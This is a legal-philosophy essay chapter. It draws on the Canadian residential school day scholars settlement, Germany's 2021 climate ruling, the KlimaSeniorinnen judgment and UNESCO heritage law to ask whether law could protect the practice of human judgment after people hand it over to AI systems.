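Courts have seldom had to deal with the loss of an ability that a whole community shared. The clearest example is a Canadian class action over Indigenous languages and cultures. From 1920 Canadian law required Indigenous children between 7 and 15 to attend a residential school or another federal school. Residential schools separated children from their families' languages and traditions to assimilate them, and the last one closed in 1997. A 2006 settlement paid former boarders $10,000 for their first school year and $3,000 for each later one, but these payments excluded day scholars, the pupils who went home every evening. In 2012 two First Nations leaders, Shane Gottfriedson and Garry Feschuk, sued the federal government.

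The case had three classes of claimant: survivors, who had been day scholars themselves; their descendants; and bands, the legal entities through which First Nations communities act. The Federal Court of Canada (2021) approved a settlement for the survivors and descendants. Each survivor who claimed would get $10,000, even if she had attended for only part of a school year, and would not have to recount what had happened to her. An expert estimated that about 15,500 day scholars had been alive in 2005, which would put the total near $155 million. Descendants got no payment of their own but shared with the survivors in a $50 million fund for healing, education, language and culture. If a day scholar had died after May 2005, one descendant could claim the $10,000 on behalf of the estate.

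Many class members objected that $10,000 was too little. But almost everyone who spoke at the hearing, including people who opposed the settlement, agreed that nobody could put a figure on the loss. A flat payment avoids the need to value each person's loss, so a woman who lost her first language completely gets the same as a man who kept most of his.

The bands had to wait because the parties separated their claim so that ageing survivors could receive compensation in their lifetimes, as the government's backgrounder, *Settlement Agreement reached in Band Class Litigation* (2023), explains. In its second decision, the Federal Court of Canada (2023) approved $2.8 billion for 325 bands, or about $8.6 million each on average. The money goes into a trust controlled by a board of nine Indigenous directors, eight chosen by the bands and one by the government. Each band gets $200,000 to plan how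 to revive and protect its language, culture and heritage, then start-up money and a share of the trust's income for twenty years.

The government said the $2.8 billion did not put a value on what the bands had lost, because doing so was impossible. Justice Ann Marie McDonald said the court could not have given the bands this type of relief even if they had won every issue at trial. So the remedy that best suited the loss, long-term control over money for rebuilding, came from negotiation. A government that was confident of winning, or cared less about reconciliation, might never have offered it.

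The bands' claim shows how the law can treat the loss of a shared practice as a wrong to somebody. One question for trial was whether Canada had breached a duty owed to the bands not to destroy their language and culture. This directed duty avoids the puzzle of how to divide a language among individual speakers. But no court has ruled on whether the duty exists. Canada denied breaching any such duty, and both settlements ended the claims without a trial.

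The descendants in the case most resemble the successors, since some of them never acquired what their parents or grandparents had lost. They are also the only class whose members got neither a payment of their own nor control of a large trust. This may reflect bargaining more than principle, but it is not encouraging for successors who might sue.

Beyond this, the comparison soon fails. The Canadian government forced children into schools it had designed to destroy their cultures, a policy the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called "cultural genocide". Nobody does anything similar in the peaceful handover. The bands also had chiefs who could sue on their behalf and a government outside the bands to sue. Humanity has no such representative, and if all of humanity has lost its judgment, there is nobody outside it to pay compensation.

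The case was also discouragingly slow. The claimants filed it in August 2012, and the court approved the bands' settlement in March 2023. A girl who was four when they filed would have been fourteen or fifteen when the settlement was approved.

### The freedom of people already alive

One way to help such a girl is to let her sue before she has lost anything. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed something similar in a climate change case, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. A statute required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but included too little about what would happen after that. The complainants included children and teenagers, people living on German islands, people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations.

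The court reasoned that because the constitution obliges the state to limit global warming, Germany can emit only so much more carbon dioxide. Whatever it emits before 2030 permanently uses up part of that budget, and the more it uses, the harsher later restrictions will have to be. Since almost everything people do causes emissions, those restrictions could affect almost every kind of freedom. The court concluded that the statute already partly determined how free the complainants would be in the 2030s, and that the legislature had to justify this now, while it could still change course. The court found that the statute violated the rights of the complainants living in Germany, and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030.

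These complainants won by asserting their own future freedom. The court said they were not asserting the rights of unborn people, who have no fundamental rights yet. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but called this duty "solely objective", which in German constitutional law means that no individual has a right to its performance. In the terms used here, the duty is undirected. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, a commentary on the order, describes the court as inventing a duty to respect the future rights of generations already living.

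This is promising for a child in the second generation of the handover. She too is alive, and adults are now making choices that will irreversibly narrow what she can do at thirty. If the court's reasoning applied to her, she could complain now. But the German complainants expected the law to restrict them later, because the constitution would demand it. No law will forbid the girl to exercise judgment. She will be as free as anyone to decide whether to have an operation, but she won't know how. To rule for her, a court would have to hold that making a freedom useless is like taking it away, which the German court did not need to decide.

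Her lawyer might do better with another passage in the same order. Some complainants had claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The court left open how far such a right exists, but it imagined an environment so badly damaged that the state could still protect people's lives, health and property but not the other things that social, cultural and political life requires. A right to minimum conditions might then matter independently. The handover is a little like that, since people are safe and well but can no longer argue usefully about how to govern themselves. Building a case on a remark about toxic environments would be risky, but the court did recognise there that a state can fail its citizens even while keeping them healthy.

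### Four women and an association

Climate change affects nearly everybody, which makes it hard for any one person to show that she is a victim. The loss of a shared practice raises the same problem. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with the problem for climate change by treating individuals and associations differently. Four older Swiss women and an association of more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves endangered women of their age.

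The court held that the right to respect for private and family life includes a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health, well-being and quality of life. But an individual can complain only if she is very heavily exposed to those effects and urgently needs individual protection. The court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Heatwaves had made their lives worse, but they could take reasonable precautions, and belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough.

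The association did not have to meet this threshold, or show that any of its members would have met it. It had to be lawfully established, to exist to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people in the country, and to be genuinely qualified to represent them. It met these conditions, and the court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right. The court awarded the association €80,000 in costs but no damages, because it had not asked for any. The court left the detailed measures to the Swiss government, under the supervision of a committee of European ministers.

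Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for the association. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* goes further and argues that the judgment effectively excludes individual victims. The contrast is odd if the association is just a collection of individual claimants, because a group of 2,000 people who don't count as victims should not count as a victim either. It makes more sense if the association's role is to bring to court a problem that is serious for the group as a whole but too widely shared for any member to prove that it especially affects her.

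People who still exercise their own judgment would want to bring a similar claim. None of them could show that the loss of judgment had affected her much more than her neighbour, but 10,000 of them could form a serious association. It might also speak for children, as "other affected individuals", though their parents would probably object.

The league would still need an underlying right. The Swiss association relied on its members' health and well-being, and had scientific evidence that heatwaves kill older women, but the holdouts' health has improved since the handover. The European Court of Human Rights also ruled out purely abstract complaints that life is getting worse for everyone, which ignore the effect on particular people or groups, and the league's complaint would be uncomfortably close to that. Tim Eicke, one of the seventeen judges, thought the majority went too far even in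 the climate case by creating a new right with no basis in the Convention's text.

The league also could not sue on behalf of people born much later. The court noted that states' obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to individuals who are now alive. It mentioned future generations mainly as a reason for judges to scrutinise governments more closely, since people who do not yet exist cannot vote and politicians tend to favour the short term. An association can draw attention to future generations, but the league will no longer exist when they are born because no holdouts will be left to run it.

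### Bark cloth and a water court

States can also take on a duty to keep a practice alive without giving anyone a right to it. UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) covers practices and skills that communities regard as part of their heritage, such as crafts, festivals and oral traditions. Under Article 11, each state must take the necessary measures to safeguard the heritage in its territory and must identify it with the participation of communities and other groups. The convention gives practitioners no way to sue a state that neglects their art.

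UNESCO's brochure *What is Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2011) describes a case fairly close to the handover of judgment to AI systems. People in Uganda made cloth from bark by a technique older than weaving. After Arab traders brought cotton cloth in the nineteenth century, production of bark cloth slowed and its cultural and spiritual role shrank, until people revived the craft in recent decades. Most of those who switched presumably found cotton more convenient, as the delegators find the AI systems. The craft could recover without anyone having to show that the cotton traders had wronged someone.

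UNESCO already lists some practices of judging. In 2009 it added two irrigation courts on Spain's Mediterranean coast. The one in Valencia is made up of farmers elected by other farmers, who meet outside the cathedral on Thursdays and settle water disputes orally. Because they decide real cases, the court suggests that a state could preserve human judgment in a few places without making anyone else take part.

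But heritage law protects practices that a particular community recognises as its own, and judging isn't specific to any community. A list that included the water court, a village council and a style of rabbinical argument would still leave out almost all the judging people do. An inventory also records the visible form of a practice more easily than the thinking involved. If the farmers of Valencia still met every Thursday but took each ruling from a system, an onlooker would see no difference.

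The convention is also meant for living practices, and according to the brochure, each generation changes and enriches its heritage. A delegator could claim that judgment has changed in this way, since people used to weigh reasons themselves and now do it by consulting machines. *Intangible Heritage*, a magazine article about the convention, asks whether people should revive such heritage "at any cost", and answers that some of it is likely to disappear after giving rise to something new. A state that wanted to protect judgment would need to distinguish changes that develop the practice from changes that end it.

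### What an undirected duty gains and loses

The great advantage of an undirected duty is that it can be breached without a victim. A state with a duty to keep human judgment alive breaches it by letting the last schools close, no matter who is born afterwards or how content they are. The non-identity problem does not arise, because nobody has to be worse off for the duty to be breached. A delegator cannot waive the duty, because it is not owed to her. The state can also act early, while the practice is still easy to maintain and before any court would recognize an injury.

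The drawback is that no one is entitled to demand compliance. In the German case, two environmental associations called themselves "advocates of nature", and the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint as inadmissible. The article of the constitution that protects the environment gives no individual rights. Members of parliament had repeatedly discussed adding such a right but decided against it when they reformed the constitution in 1994.

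A duty without right-holders can still matter in court. The same German order holds that a law restricting anyone's fundamental rights must be compatible with the environmental article. A person whose own freedom is at stake can therefore use the undirected duty in her argument, even though the state does not owe that duty to her. In a country whose constitution protected human judgment, a holdout could do the same if, for example, the state required her small school to take all its decisions from an AI system. She would be suing over her own freedom to run a school, but the state would have to explain how the requirement was compatible with its duty to protect human judgment. She could not, however, challenge a ministry that merely allowed every other school to hand its decisions to AI.

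A legislature could fill this gap by allowing associations to sue over the ministry's duty itself, as many European countries do in environmental matters. This would make the duty enforceable without turning it into a right. On Hart's theory, a right-holder can release the other party from its duty, so an association that could not excuse the ministry from teaching judgment would not hold a right, even though it could sue.

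Undirected duties are also easier to trade away. Suppose a minister has €10 million and can either keep a school of judgment open for 500 children or buy scanners that will save 20 lives over the next few years. If the duty to preserve judgment is undirected, she can weigh one good against the other, and will probably buy the scanners. If each of the 500 children has a right to the lessons, she needs to find some of the money elsewhere, or at least explain to them why they must go without. The German environmental article works like an undirected duty, in that it has no absolute priority and judges and legislators must balance it against other constitutional interests.

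The German court added that the duty to act on climate change gains weight as the climate gets worse. A duty to preserve judgment ought to work similarly, since losing one of ten thousand teachers hardly matters, but losing one of the last three might end the practice. Yet political support would tend to weaken as the duty grew, because each year the systems would be a little better and the people who could judge would be a little fewer, with fewer votes. A legislature that took the duty seriously would therefore set a minimum, such as a number of trained teachers the country must keep, while most voters still understood what it was for.

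### A practice that people want to leave

A liberal will object that the state should not maintain a practice that people have freely left. Citizens should decide for themselves whether to spend their evenings arguing about a bridge. If nearly all of them would rather go sailing, a government that taxes them to pay for forums is imposing a minority's taste, and drafting them onto juries is worse.

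The objection seems right about drafting adults, at least if the duty to preserve judgment is the only reason for drafting them. It is much weaker against spending public money on something that adults may ignore. Governments support opera houses and rare breeds of sheep, and most taxpayers who never visit either do not think this oppresses them. Some liberals do think all such spending is unjust, but their objection applies to funding opera as well.

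The objection also assumes that people who leave a practice want it to end. A man might ask a system about his pension because it gives better advice, and still be glad to pay €20 a year so that a few thousand people keep judging. The government couldn't learn this from his decision about the pension, but it could from a vote. If most delegators voted to pay, the government would be carrying out their wishes. If they voted against paying after a proper debate, the spending would be harder to justify, because the government could appeal only to a value that most of its citizens had considered and rejected.

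Teaching children is different because a six-year-old has not given up the practice of judging. If she has a right to learn to judge, the state's duty to preserve the practice adds little while she is at school. That duty matters more for her teachers, who must make real decisions to keep up their own judgment. They would still have pupils to teach in a year when no other adult wanted to join them, even if paying them to make those decisions might then look absurd.
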